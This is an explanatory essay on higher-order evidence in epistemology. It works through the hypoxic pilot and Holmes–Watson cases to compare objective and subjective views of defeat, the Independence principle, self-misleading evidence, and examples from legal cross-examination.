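# Higher-order evidence and recognition: when evidence of one's own unreliability undermines a belief

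## What is higher-order evidence, and what would it be to recognise it?

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well a person has reasoned, rather than about the subject of her reasoning. Examples include signs that she is drugged, short of sleep or biased, and the news that an equally competent colleague reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. The term comes from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief. Whiting's *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* traces it to a debate in the mid-2000s about disagreement between equally well-placed people, but the worry that one's own reasoning may be unreliable is much older. Descartes gave up proofs he had accepted because he saw other men make mistakes in simple geometry and thought himself just as likely to.

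Many philosophers hold that higher-order evidence can leave a belief unjustified even when the reasoning behind it was sound, though others deny this. Those who accept the claim disagree about how much the person has to notice before the belief becomes unjustified, and "noticing" can mean several different things.

The standard example, from Elga's *Lucky to be rational* (2008), concerns a pilot at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgement while leaving the sufferer confident and relaxed. In the version in Schoenfield's *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (2018), a pilot called Aisha wonders whether she has enough fuel to fly to Hawaii. She knows that the evidence from her dials, gauges and maps supports either "yes" or "no" to a degree of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. After a complex calculation, she concludes that she has enough fuel, which is the answer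 her evidence supports. She then realises that she is flying high enough to be at great risk of hypoxia. She knows that pilots who do this kind of reasoning at this altitude reach the correct conclusion only 50% of the time.

DiPaolo (2016), in *Higher-Order Defeat Is Object-Independent*, puts figures into a similar story. A full tank lasts 20,000 miles, and the tank is three-quarters full. Hawaii is 16,000 miles from the point of departure, and the pilot has flown 5,000 of them, so she has fuel for 15,000 miles and 11,000 miles to go. The oxygen in the cabin plays no part in this calculation. Even so, it would seem reckless to ignore the altitude and fly on, and Elga thinks that the pilot would be unreasonable to stay confident even if the altitude had no effect on her and her calculation was flawless. Some of the philosophers Schoenfield discusses think Aisha's confidence should be 0.5,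 to match the pilots' record. Others think it should stay at 0.99, because facts about her state of mind have no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank.

### First-order and higher-order evidence

The dials, gauges and maps are Aisha's first-order evidence because they bear directly on whether her belief that she has enough fuel is true. Her altitude and the pilots' record are higher-order evidence. They bear on whether her reasoning was sound, and only indirectly, if at all, on whether she has enough fuel.

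Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, traces the difference to two ways people are fallible. They have limited information, and they make mistakes with the information they have. Someone who expects sun tomorrow and then sees an updated forecast may have to become less confident, but the forecast doesn't imply that her earlier thinking was flawed. If she instead learns that her weather predictions have been systematically too optimistic, she may also have to lower her confidence, but because of a fact about herself. Christensen remarks that one might hesitate to call this evidence about the weather. In another of his examples, a hospital doctor makes a diagnosis, and then a nurse tells him he has been awake for 36 hours. In a third, two friends with equally good records work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45.

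The restaurant case also shows that the same evidence can be both first-order and higher-order. The friend's answer is some evidence that the share is $45, and it is also evidence that one of the two has made a mistake. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* says it would be more accurate to speak of higher-order effects of evidence, though it keeps the usual term.

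Higher-order evidence has no agreed definition. Whiting defines it broadly, to include evidence about what evidence one has, how strongly and in which direction it points, what one may or must believe on the basis of it, and one's capacity to judge any of these things. Aisha's evidence concerns her capacity to judge. Smithies, in *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence*, prefers a narrower definition, on which higher-order evidence concerns only whether a person's beliefs respond properly to her evidence, because he denies that anyone can have misleading evidence about what her evidence supports. Higher-order evidence is also fairly common outside philosophy. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026) analyse cross-examination in court as a practice whose main goal is to undermine a witness's testimony with such evidence.

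### Justification and rationality

A belief is justified when the person has good enough grounds for it, even if it is false. Many writers in this debate use "justified" and "rational" interchangeably for beliefs. Much of the apparent disagreement about the pilot arises because people are talking about different sides of two distinctions.

A person has propositional justification for a belief when they have good enough grounds for it, whether or not they hold it on those grounds. They have doxastic justification when they hold the belief on good grounds and in the proper way. Sturgeon's *Rationality and Higher-order Awareness* (2022) illustrates the difference with Sherlock Holmes and Watson. Both have seen the evidence that the butler committed the murder, and both believe he did. Holmes believes it because of the evidence, but Watson believes it because he has a visceral bias against Scots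 and the butler is Scottish. Both men have propositional justification, but only Holmes has doxastic justification.

The words "in the proper way" are there because of a case that John Turri devised and Tiozzo (2022) retells in *Explaining Higher-order Defeat*. Someone bases a belief on good evidence, but his only reason for thinking that the evidence supports the belief is that he read so in the tea leaves. There is still something wrong with the way he holds the belief.

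Before Aisha noticed her altitude, her belief about the fuel had both propositional and doxastic justification. If the warning takes away some of that justification, it might be the propositional kind, so that her total evidence no longer supports the belief. Or it might be only the doxastic kind, so that her grounds are as good as before but she can no longer properly base a belief on them. Philosophers who agree that the warning undermines her justification disagree about which kind she loses.

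The other distinction is between substantive and structural rationality. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to one's reasons, which for beliefs are mainly one's evidence. Structural rationality is having attitudes that cohere with one another, whatever the evidence. If a woman intends to catch the morning ferry and believes she must set an alarm to do so, but does not intend to set one, she is structurally irrational, whether or not the trip is a good idea.

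Higher-order evidence seems able to separate the two. Whiting describes a detective whose clues suggest that the butler is innocent, but whose assistant tells him that it would be irrational to believe this. If the detective follows both the clues and the assistant, he ends up believing that the butler is innocent and that he ought not to believe it. Some of his evidence supports each belief, but the two beliefs fit together poorly. Philosophers use the term "epistemic akrasia" for believing something while judging that one is not justified in believing it. Akrasia is the Greek name for acting against one's better judgement. According to the enkratic requirement, epistemic akrasia is irrational. Aisha would violate the requirement if she thought, "I have enough fuel, but I am not justified in believing that I do." Some philosophers, known as level-splitters, hold that she could be justified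 in both beliefs.

### How a belief loses its justification

In epistemology, a belief is defeated when something the agent learns, believes or should have learned removes or reduces its justification. Whatever does this is called a defeater. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, a man hears water pattering on the back window and believes that it is raining. His wife comes in through the front door, dry, and says that the neighbour is spraying the house with a hose. His belief is now unjustified. If she says it with her usual teasing look, his belief may only become less justified.

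John Pollock, whose work shaped this subject, distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the belief is false. If someone believes that all swans are white because the many swans he has seen were all white, learning of a black swan gives him a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the ground of the belief does not support it. If someone believes that a wall is red because it looks red, learning that a red light is shining on it gives her an undercutting defeater. The wall would look red under that light whatever its colour, so its looking red is no longer much evidence that it is red, but the light is not evidence that the wall is some other colour.

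Aisha's warning does not rebut her belief, since being short of oxygen does not make an empty tank any more likely. One might naturally file it under undercutting instead. Smithies argues that this is a mistake, and he uses probabilities to show why. The red light lowers the probability that the wall is red, given the way it looks:

P(red | looks red, and the light is red) < P(red | looks red)

He takes a drop of this sort to be the mark of anything that weakens the support a piece of evidence gives to a conclusion. Now apply the test to the pilot. The figures for the tank and the distance entail that she has enough fuel: if they are correct, the conclusion cannot be false. Adding a further premise never breaks an entailment, so the probability stays where it was:

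P(enough fuel | figures, and hypoxia) = P(enough fuel | figures) = 1

By this test, the warning leaves her evidence exactly as strong as it was. Smithies still thinks the warning destroys her knowledge that she has enough fuel, so he concludes that it must do so in some way other than by weakening her evidence. The argument depends on measuring support by probability, and it is clearest where the evidence entails the conclusion. Christensen thinks the point also applies to weaker evidence. He imagines a juror who has strong evidence against a man called Jocko, including video footage of him bragging about the murder. The juror then learns that someone has slipped him a drug that distorts people's sense of what explains what. This changes neither the footage nor its connection with Jocko's guilt, since neither depends on anything about the juror. If the juror had instead learned that Jocko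 has an identical twin who shares all the incriminating traits, the evidence itself would have pointed less clearly at Jocko.

For reasons like these, several philosophers treat higher-order defeat as a distinct kind of defeat with its own peculiarities. Schechter's *Rational Defeat Beyond Belief*, for instance, lists the higher-order defeater alongside the rebutter and the undercutter.

One difference is that higher-order evidence can cast doubt on whether a belief was ever rational. When the observer of the wall finds out about the red light, she can still say that her belief was perfectly rational until then, and so can the man with the swans. Aisha can't say this if she takes the warning seriously, because she has to doubt whether her evidence ever supported her conclusion and whether she handled it properly.

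DiPaolo adds that higher-order defeat is "object-independent", meaning that whether a person should revise a belief does not depend on the belief's content. Learning that a wall is lit by red light undermines the belief that it is red, but not the belief that it isn't. By contrast, if two pilots in the same danger reach opposite conclusions about whether they have enough fuel, and the warning about oxygen gives either of them reason to revise, it gives the other the same reason. DiPaolo makes this claim only for standard cases, and it covers whether to revise, not what to believe instead. He imagines a Republican and a Democrat who each discover that they are habitually too pessimistic about their own party's chances. Both should revise their beliefs about the next election by becoming more confident that their own party will win, so higher-order evidence does not always call for greater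 caution.

Christensen stresses that the effect is relative to the agent. In one thought experiment, a volunteer solves a simple logic puzzle and then learns that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, without feeling any different. His confidence should fall sharply. A friend who knows about the puzzle and the drugged coffee, but drank none of it, has no reason to change her answer. Similarly, someone safely on the ground who hears Aisha's gauge readings over the radio can go on believing that she has enough fuel.

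The relativity holds even between a person and her later self. Suppose a scientist will get the result of an experiment on Monday. On Sunday she can think, "If the result is positive, the hypothesis is very probably true, whether or not somebody drugs my breakfast tomorrow." But if on Monday she sees a positive result and has good evidence that somebody did drug her breakfast, she should not be confident of the hypothesis. An ordinary undercutter produces no such mismatch. If she suspects on Monday that a power surge has upset her instrument, she should discount the positive result, and she can already see on Sunday that a result obtained that way would give the hypothesis little support.

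### Why the cases involve misleading evidence

In nearly all these examples, the person reasoned correctly and the higher-order evidence is misleading. Tal explains why in *Is Higher-Order Evidence Evidence?*. If someone learns something that suggests a belief of hers is irrational, and it is, then she already had reason to correct it on her original evidence, and the belief had no justification to lose. If the belief is rational, it does have justification to lose, but the new evidence is misleading. So we can test whether higher-order evidence takes justification away by itself only in cases where the belief is rational.

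Evidence can be true and still misleading. Aisha is at a dangerous altitude, and pilots there do get their sums wrong half the time. These facts are misleading only about her, on this occasion. In Smithies's version, the warning itself is also false. A faulty barometer shows low cabin pressure when there is no risk of hypoxia, and the pilot has no way of finding this out. Christensen argues that even a perfect reasoner could receive powerful evidence that a drug had distorted her thinking, and that it would not be rational for her simply to disregard it.

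This doesn't imply that such warnings are usually wrong. A pilot who had miscalculated would see the same altimeter reading and feel just as sure, so Aisha cannot tell by introspection whether she has miscalculated.

### Four things that recognition could mean

Under an awareness requirement, higher-order evidence defeats a belief only if the agent recognises something about that evidence. These requirements vary greatly in strength, depending on what the agent has to recognise.

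The least demanding account of recognising higher-order evidence is that one has the evidence, though even this takes more than an altimeter on the control panel. For Tiozzo, a person possesses higher-order evidence only if she can access it and is able to evaluate it properly. Aisha has to know her altitude and know about hypoxia. Tiozzo's later paper, *A Defense of Doxastic Defeaters*, reports the general assumption that possessed evidence must lie within one's epistemic reach. A passenger who can read the altimeter but has never heard of hypoxia does not have the evidence that Aisha has. On what philosophers call the objective view of defeat, a belief loses its justification if the agent has strong enough higher-order evidence, whatever she makes of that evidence.

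Knowing what one's belief is based on is a further matter. Sturgeon imagines someone who asks 100 people on a street about their politics, is told by 87 that they are Republicans, and believes most of the neighbourhood is Republican. Then she discovers that people on this street answer questions by tossing a coin. She should give up her belief if it came from the poll, but keep it if it came from a political demographer she trusts. Ordinary people know which source their belief came from, and Sturgeon argues that this knowledge plays a large part when a belief loses its support.

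Aisha could lack this recognition while having the evidence about her altitude. Suppose she has read the altimeter and knows about hypoxia, but misremembers where her confidence about the fuel came from. She believes the ground crew gave her the answer before take-off, when she worked it out herself ten minutes ago in thin air. She has good evidence that her reasoning at this height is unreliable, but she does not connect it with this belief. The distinction between having the evidence and recognising it is not perfectly sharp, because on Sturgeon's own account one possesses a reason for a belief only if one is aware of it, at least implicitly, as a reason for that belief. Someone who says the same about reasons for doubt might deny that Aisha fully has the evidence in this case.

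Aisha might also know exactly where her belief came from and still not judge it unjustified. She remembers doing the sum at altitude and knows the pilots' record, but decides that her own case is different. Perhaps she feels clear-headed, as people with hypoxia often do, or badly wants to reach Hawaii. Tiozzo observes that this can easily happen when evidence is complicated or when bias and wishful thinking get in the way. On the subjective view of defeat, a belief is defeated if and only if the agent comes to believe that it is not rational, so Aisha's belief would not be defeated if she dismissed the warning, although it would be on the objective view.

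The remaining possibility concerns what the agent can or should judge, whether or not she does. *Objectivist conditions for defeat and evolutionary debunking arguments* (2019) describes one such position, on which a belief is also defeated if an idealised agent would take it to be defeated. Other philosophers speak of normative defeaters, which are evidence or doubts that the agent lacks but ought to have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a related example from Gilbert Harman. You saw your friend Donald off to Italy, and he is there. But he has arranged for you to receive letters postmarked San Francisco that say he is in California, and they are lying unopened in your mail. Some philosophers think that you no longer know where he is. It is a further claim that the unopened letters make your belief unjustified.

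A person can judge a belief unjustified without being obliged to. Suppose that Aisha is flying low, with plenty of oxygen, when she suspects on a whim that somebody has drugged her coffee and concludes that she cannot trust her sum. She was able to make this judgement, but nothing obliged her to. Tiozzo, who tells a similar story about Watson, accepts that on the subjective view her belief is still defeated. Now suppose instead that she climbs to a dangerous height and never looks at the altimeter, although her training requires her to check it before relying on a calculation. She does not have the evidence, and she has not asked herself where her belief came from or whether it is any good. But she ought to have looked, and doing so would have given her reason to doubt her sum.

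## Is it enough that the agent has the evidence?

Tiozzo, who rejects the objective view, states it as the claim that a belief suffers higher-order defeat if and only if the person has higher-order evidence strong enough to indicate that the belief is not rational. On this view, if Aisha reads the altimeter, remembers the pilots' record, feels perfectly clear-headed and flies on, her belief that she has enough fuel is no better justified than if the evidence had alarmed her.

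He thinks that most defenders of higher-order defeat rely on something like this, and he quotes three of them, none of whom mentions what the person concludes from the evidence. Jonathan Matheson holds that if a person's higher-order evidence indicates that her first-order evidence does not support a belief, her total evidence does not support it. Richard Feldman writes that higher-order evidence often greatly affects the status of first-order beliefs. Christensen writes that it affects what even an ideal agent may rationally believe.

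Feldman and Matheson assume that a warning changes what the total evidence supports much as ordinary evidence does. Someone who expects a sunny day and then sees black clouds has weaker grounds for her belief, even if she doesn't realize the clouds matter. If evidence that a belief came from an unreliable process works the same way, Aisha's gauges and her altitude, taken together, no longer support her belief.

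A principle called Rational Reflection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, suggests how far her confidence should fall. It ties a person's confidence in a claim A, written Cr, to the confidence that would be rational, written Pr:

Cr(A | Pr(A) = n) = n

In words, on the supposition that the rational degree of confidence in A is n, one's own confidence should be n. Suppose the warning makes it equally likely that Aisha's evidence warrants a confidence of 0.99 and that it warrants 0.01. Her confidence should then be the average of the two, weighted by their likelihood:

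0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

This matches the pilots' record. But the principle only relates Aisha's confidence to her opinion about what confidence is rational. If she dismisses the warning and stays certain that 0.99 is rational, she satisfies the principle with a confidence of 0.99. A defender of the objective view has to add that her opinion about what is rational should have changed in response to the warning in order to fault her.

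Christensen is an objectivist of a different sort. As Smithies explains his position, the fuel figures support Aisha's belief as well as they did before the warning, but she cannot respect the figures, respect the warning and keep her beliefs coherent all at once. Christensen thinks the best she can do is to "bracket" the figures, which means refraining from believing what they support. So he agrees with Feldman and Matheson that the warning changes what it is rational for her to believe, but he does not think it weakens her evidence.

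### What it takes to have the evidence

Tiozzo holds that having higher-order evidence requires access to it and the ability to evaluate it. Silva (2020), in *Possessing reasons*, examines access more closely. He treats reasons as facts and asks how a person must be related to a fact before it can justify any of her beliefs. The fact that an oak is 613 inches tall is a conclusive reason to believe that it is between 612 and 614 inches tall. But that fact can't justify that belief for someone who is looking at the tree and has no idea how tall it is.

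One answer is that an agent has a fact as a reason only if she knows it. Silva thinks this demands too much. He imagines a guest who gazes absently at a carpet of coloured squares while absorbed in a philosophical conversation. She forms no beliefs about the carpet, although she could easily see that each colour occurs exactly four times and that two of the colours are shades of blue. Silva judges that she is not justified in failing to believe that there are more blue squares than squares of any other colour, though he would not blame her for it. If so, she must already have the facts that settle the matter. He concludes that a person has a fact as a reason only if she is in a position to be aware of it. By being aware of a fact, he means representing it truly and not by accident, which she can do without believing it.

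The part about accident excludes lucky guesses. Silva takes from Clayton Littlejohn the case of Agnes, whose experiences all come from a machine. It seems to her that her brother is crossing the stage at his graduation, and by coincidence he is. Agnes is right, but she is too cut off from the event to have it as a reason for anything. The same would apply if Aisha suspected on a whim that somebody had drugged her coffee. Even if she were right, her hunch wouldn't give her that fact as a reason for doubt, and on the objective view it wouldn't undermine her belief.

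In a variant of the case, the altimeter is in plain sight, but Aisha is busy talking on the radio and has not read it. Tiozzo would say that she does not yet have the evidence, because she does not know her altitude. Silva's condition is met, because Aisha would become aware of her altitude if she attended to what is in front of her. But Silva offers this only as a necessary condition for having a reason, and he allows that having a reason may also require the ability to use it.

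These conditions make the objective view depend partly on recognition. If Aisha can evaluate her altitude properly, she can see that the reading casts doubt on her reasoning. But she can have this ability without using it, just as a doctor who knows what a rash means can overlook it in his own child. The objective view therefore requires only that she be able to recognise the significance of the evidence.

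The ability condition has an awkward result when a warning is accurate. Suppose a pilot calculates correctly while she has plenty of oxygen, then climbs until she is too short of it to understand what her altitude implies. By Tiozzo's standard she no longer possesses the higher-order evidence, so on the objective view nothing has defeated her belief, even though she badly needs the warning. A defender could reply that the relevant ability is the one she has in normal conditions. That seems reasonable, but it makes the view depend less on what she could recognise now and more on what she ought to recognise.

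Defeat can also depend on how reflective someone is. A woman holds a ticket in a lottery with very long odds and believes, correctly, that it will lose. Silva thinks the odds give her a reason for this belief, but that most mature thinkers also notice that the ticket might win and see that they therefore don't know it will lose. He thinks this gives them a further reason, which defeats their justification. Someone with the same ticket who lacked that further reason could still be justified in believing it will lose.

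### May one use the challenged reasoning to answer the challenge?

Suppose Aisha does think about the warning, but reasons that it doesn't apply to her. She accepts that half of all pilots get such sums wrong at this height. But she thinks that the figures show there is enough fuel, and that is what she concluded, so she must be immune. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument, which supporters of higher-order defeat regard as dogmatic. A pilot who had miscalculated could argue the same way and find the argument just as convincing.

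Christensen rules out the argument with a principle he calls Independence, which he first stated for disagreement. When someone assesses another person's belief to decide whether to change her own, she should do so independently of the reasoning behind her own. He applies the same idea to higher-order evidence in general, so Aisha may not dismiss a challenge to her calculation by relying on that calculation. Once she sets it aside, she is left with her altitude, the pilots' record and whatever else she knows about her condition, and these give her only an even chance of being right.

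Thomas Kelly objects that this makes rationality too easy to achieve. Someone could reason badly at first, adjust her confidence when a warning arrives, and end up fully rational because her mishandling of the original evidence no longer counts against her. Christensen replies that she responded well to the warning but is still less rational overall than someone who did every step properly.

A second group of objections concerns what one has to set aside. Facts about someone's reasoning are often relevant to whether a warning applies to it. Suppose that a shortage of oxygen spoils long calculations but leaves people able to tell which of two numbers is larger. The ground crew gave Aisha both her range and her distance, so she only had to compare 15,000 with 11,000. It would be perverse to forbid her to take this into account, yet she can't do so without examining the very reasoning under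 suspicion. Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving, Kelly, and Errol Lord have pressed objections of this general kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christensen accepts that a single piece of evidence can have several effects and that one should set aside only some of them. On this view, Aisha may use the fact that she only compared two numbers, but she may not assume that she did so correctly.

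How much protection a person's beliefs have also depends on how Independence is worded. One version requires her to revise a belief to the extent that she lacks good independent reason to trust it. Another requires her to revise it to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. Katia Vavova and Christensen both argue that only the first leads to widespread scepticism. Very few people would have good reason to trust their moral or religious beliefs after setting aside all the thinking behind them, so the first version would require most people to revise those beliefs. The second would require this only if they had a positive reason for doubt, such as Aisha's altitude.

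Tiozzo adds that Independence is a poor premise for establishing higher-order defeat, since Christensen himself calls it the focal point of the dispute. Independence also doesn't establish the whole objective view, because it restricts only how a person may evaluate a challenge. It rules out Aisha's arguing that she must be immune, but it doesn't apply if she knows her altitude and never thinks about it, since she then hasn't evaluated any challenge. If the objective view is right about that case too, the reason must lie in what her evidence supports or in how she holds her belief.

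### Can evidence mislead about what it supports?

Tiozzo's main argument against the objective view relies on another story about Holmes and Watson. The two men examine a crime scene. Watson, a promising apprentice, evaluates the clues correctly and concludes that the butler did it. Holmes, who is famously good at evaluating evidence, makes a rare mistake and tells Watson that the clues do not support this conclusion.

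The clues strongly support the butler's guilt, but Holmes's expert testimony strongly supports the claim that they do not. Tiozzo finds it plausible that Watson's total evidence therefore supports believing both that the butler did it and that the evidence does not support believing so. Evidence that supports a falsehood about what it supports is called self-misleading. If Watson's evidence is self-misleading, his belief about the butler keeps its propositional justification even though he has strong higher-order evidence that it is not rational. Having such evidence is then not enough for defeat, at least if defeat means losing propositional justification.

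Tiozzo considers two ways of rescuing the objective view. Feldman suggests that a person can reflect that they have reason to believe something only if their evidence supports it, that their evidence does not support it, and that they should therefore suspend judgement. But this reflection defeats the belief only if the person completes it. If Watson decides that Holmes is wrong, he never forms the belief that would have defeated his original one. Sophie Horowitz argues instead that total evidence cannot support an incoherent set of attitudes, because epistemic akrasia is never ideally rational. Tiozzo answers that Watson is akratic only if he judges his own belief irrational. In both cases, he says, the objective view becomes the subjective view, on which the agent's own judgement defeats the belief.

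His answer to Feldman is good, but his answer to Horowitz is weaker, because her claim is about which beliefs the evidence can support together, not which beliefs Watson holds. If it is rational to believe whatever one's evidence supports, and Watson could never rationally hold both beliefs, then his evidence cannot support both, whether or not he has formed the second.

Skipper makes this argument precise in *Higher-Order Defeat and the Impossibility of Self-Misleading Evidence*. He was replying to the philosopher Alex Worsnip and does not discuss Watson, but his proof applies to Watson's case. One premise is evidentialism, which here means that a belief is rationally permitted if and only if the evidence sufficiently supports it, and rationally required if and only if the evidence decisively supports it. The other is the enkratic requirement, which rules out believing something while believing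 that one must not. Suppose that Watson's evidence decisively supports believing that the butler did it, but also sufficiently supports believing that this first belief has too little support. By evidentialism, he is required to hold the first belief and permitted to hold the second. Since a belief with too little support is forbidden, he may also believe that his belief about the butler is forbidden. He may then hold that belief while believing that he must not, which contradicts the enkratic requirement.

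The step from "too little support" to "forbidden" needs a further assumption, that anyone permitted to believe something is also permitted to believe its necessary consequences. Skipper grants that this is controversial. The proof also does not rule out milder cases. If the clues permit Watson to believe the butler is guilty but do not require it, his evidence might also permit him to believe that the clues fall short.

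The proof shows that something in Watson's case must be given up, but not what. Skipper explores this question with the example of John, whose long experience and good crash record support his belief that he is a better driver than average. John then reads in a newspaper that people, and men especially, tend to overestimate their driving. Skipper points out that a whole body of evidence need not support what a part of it supports. So even if John's record supports his belief and the newspaper supports doubts about that belief, it doesn't follow that his total evidence supports both. John can go on thinking that his record supports his belief only if he assumes that the newspaper's information is misleading about him, and that assumption begs the question.

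On Skipper's own account, higher-order evidence acts on conditional beliefs, which express what a person takes one thing to show about another. Before Holmes spoke, it was rational for Watson to believe that the butler did it, given the clues. Afterwards, on this account, he should suspend judgement given the same clues, which means he may no longer treat them as showing that the butler is guilty. His total evidence then supports Holmes's claim and no longer supports the butler's guilt. This happens whether or not Watson revises any of his beliefs, so if Skipper is right, the objective view does not collapse.

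The account also explains why the drugged coffee in Christensen's example should lower the volunteer's confidence but not his friend's. Only the volunteer gets a reason to revise his view of what his working shows.

Smithies's argument from entailment, which he aims at Feldman, also applies to Skipper's account. If Aisha's figures entail that she has enough fuel, then "given these figures, there is enough fuel" cannot be false, yet on Skipper's account it may stop being rational for her to believe it. Anyone who wants evidential support to obey logic and probability, as Smithies does, will find that hard to accept. Skipper's account also lets higher-order evidence add support for a belief. A student called Sophie makes mistakes in a proof and wrongly concludes that a formula is not a tautology. Her classmates all make the same error, and her professor assures them that they are right. Skipper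 thinks her total evidence now supports her conclusion, although her proof never did. He finds this intuitive, and it may be, since a professor's word is usually good evidence.

Skipper also gives no detailed rule for how much a given warning should change a person's conditional beliefs, and he doesn't deal with people who cannot tell what their evidence is, as opposed to what it supports. The second gap matters here because Tiozzo relies partly on Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's remark that hardly anyone thinks a person's evidence always makes it certain what that evidence is.

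Even if self-misleading evidence is impossible, the objective view does not follow. Smithies also denies that such evidence is possible, and he draws the opposite conclusion about Watson's kind of case. He proposes that whenever the evidence gives a claim a certain probability, it also makes it certain that the claim has that probability:

If P(p) = n, then P(P(p) = n) = 1

On this principle, Holmes can make it probable for Watson that Watson handled the clues badly, but not that the clues fail to support the butler's guilt. Watson's evidence supports believing that the butler did it, that the clues show this, and that Watson was lucky to get it right. Smithies thus avoids the conflict by holding that the clues still support the butler's guilt despite the testimony. Skipper avoids it by holding that the testimony cancels this support, so only Skipper's view gives propositional defeat.

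### Losing only doxastic justification

An objectivist can grant that Watson's clues are as good as ever but maintain that he no longer holds his belief properly. This fits the idea that Holmes's testimony is about Watson rather than the butler. But on the standard account of doxastic justification, a person's belief is justified if they have good evidence for it and base it on that evidence. Watson meets both conditions, so doxastic justification must require something more.

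Turri's tea-leaf reader also meets both conditions, but he still does not hold his belief properly. Han van Wietmarschen, whose proposal Tiozzo reports, requires the right kind of reasoning process. Watson would have to take Holmes's testimony into account, and he could reasonably do so only by bracketing his own reasoning about the clues. If he relies on that reasoning anyway, his belief is not doxastically justified.

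Tiozzo objects that this confuses two pieces of reasoning. If Watson hears Holmes and decides that Holmes must be mistaken, he may be reasoning badly about Holmes, but his reasoning from the clues to the butler's guilt might still be impeccable. One could insist that a belief is justified only if the person has also reasoned properly about whether the evidence supports it, but then that second piece of reasoning would need a third to justify it, and so on without end. If Watson had accepted Holmes's verdict and still believed the butler was guilty, he would certainly be reasoning badly. But then his own judgement would defeat his belief, so Tiozzo concludes that the doxastic version also collapses into the subjective view. He thinks the tea-leaf case is different because that man takes his evidence to support his belief for the wrong reason, while Watson presumably does so for the right one.

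A defender of the doxastic version can reply that the regress arises only if every belief needs a further piece of good reasoning behind it. The defender can require only that the person have no strong, unanswered reason to distrust her reasoning. Most people meet that condition most of the time without thinking about it, and Watson met it until Holmes spoke. The comparison with the tea leaves is harder to settle. Once Holmes has spoken, Watson's confidence that the clues support his conclusion rests on his own assessment of them, which Holmes has challenged. Whether that is still "the right reason" depends on whether he may go on relying on the assessment, so the dispute leads back to Independence.

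Other arguments for the doxastic version do not rely on van Wietmarschen's requirement. In a 2017 paper summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Silva starts from the claim that it seems irrational for Aisha to act on her belief by setting off across the Pacific. This suggests that she does not know she has enough fuel. Since her evidence still supports the belief, the best explanation is that she does not hold it in a justified way. The argument does not require her to judge that her belief is irrational, because flying on seems just as reckless if she has dismissed the warning.

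Smithies explains the failure through the pilot's dispositions. In Smithies's view, a belief properly rests on good evidence only if it comes from a general disposition to believe what the evidence supports. He imagines someone who believes that red wine is good for his health. The evidence is mixed but on balance justifies the belief. However, the man would keep believing it whatever new studies showed, so he does not know it. A pilot who would stick to his calculations whatever warning he got has the same defect. When he makes an ordinary mistake on another day and his co-pilot points it out, he will ignore her too.

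The warning changes nothing about such a pilot's belief. His evidence supports it as before, and he holds it just as stubbornly. Smithies therefore concludes that the pilot does not lose his knowledge, because he never had any. A more responsive pilot has knowledge before the warning and loses it when the warning arrives, because he gives up the belief.

So Smithies agrees with the objectivists that a pilot who ignores the warning has an unjustified belief, but he does not think that acquiring the evidence removed its justification. He thinks the fault lies in how the pilot is disposed to respond. Tiozzo's charge of collapse does not apply to this account, because the test is what the pilot would do in other cases, not what he thinks of his own belief. But it is unclear how the test applies to an Aisha who nearly always heeds warnings but who, on this one occasion, is too preoccupied to connect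 her altitude with her sum and keeps her belief. The answer depends on whether the relevant disposition is her usual responsiveness or this particular lapse.

Smithies still has to explain why Aisha ought to suspend judgement even though her evidence supports the belief. He compares her with Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor has invited to review a book. It would be best for the professor to accept and deliver on time, but he has good evidence that if he accepts, he will not deliver, which would be the worst outcome, so it makes sense for him to decline. Similarly, an ideal reasoner would follow the evidence and keep the belief about the fuel, but someone with good evidence that she cannot reliably do this does better to settle for suspending judgement.

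### Higher-order evidence in court

These disputes rely on a few invented cases. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026), in *Higher-order evidence and legal cross-examination*, look for higher-order defeat in real trials. A cross-examining lawyer usually points to problems with the conditions in which the witness saw or remembered things, rather than offering direct evidence that the testimony is false. Poor lighting would cast as much doubt on testimony that cleared the defendant as on testimony that incriminated him. De Benedetto and Peruzzi find examples of four mechanisms that philosophers have proposed for higher-order defeat.

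The clearest case of bracketing is when a judge rules, after cross-examination, that a piece of testimony will not count as evidence at all. De Benedetto and Peruzzi's main example is milder. In the English case *R v. Turnbull* (1977), the defence showed that a witness had identified the accused from a brief, distant view under dim street lights, and the judge told the jury to treat the identification with caution. Their example of undercutting is the Colombian trial over the death of the student Luis Andrés Colmenares. A witness described seeing an attack on him, and the defence produced records placing that witness on duty as a security guard at a building far away.

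In outweighing, the mechanism DiPaolo favours, the evidence still supports the belief, but stronger reasons count against holding it. De Benedetto and Peruzzi find an example in the 1995 trial of O.J. Simpson. The detective who found a bloody glove on Simpson's estate denied under oath that he had ever used a racial slur, but the defence had tapes of him using one. They suggest that in the jurors' minds the reasons to distrust him outweighed the reasons to rely on the glove.

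The fourth mechanism, evidence dispossession, concerns the conditions for having evidence. The proposal is that a person can rationally base a belief on a piece of evidence only if she is competent to treat it as a reason for that belief, and that a warning about her reliability removes this competence. De Benedetto and Peruzzi's example is a witness in a Canadian murder trial who claimed to have overheard a remark showing that the killing was planned. He admitted that he had been very drunk that night, and he had not mentioned the remark in his first statement to the police. Applied to Aisha, the proposal gives objectivists a way to avoid the argument from entailment. Her figures would still entail that she has enough fuel, but she could no longer use them as reasons to believe it.

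De Benedetto and Peruzzi take the variety as an initial argument for pluralism, the view that higher-order defeat works in several ways. They allow that it might only show that nobody yet has a sufficiently general theory. Some of their cases would fit more than one label. For example, one could equally say that the drunken witness's condition undercuts his testimony. Jurors also seldom explain which mechanism influenced them.

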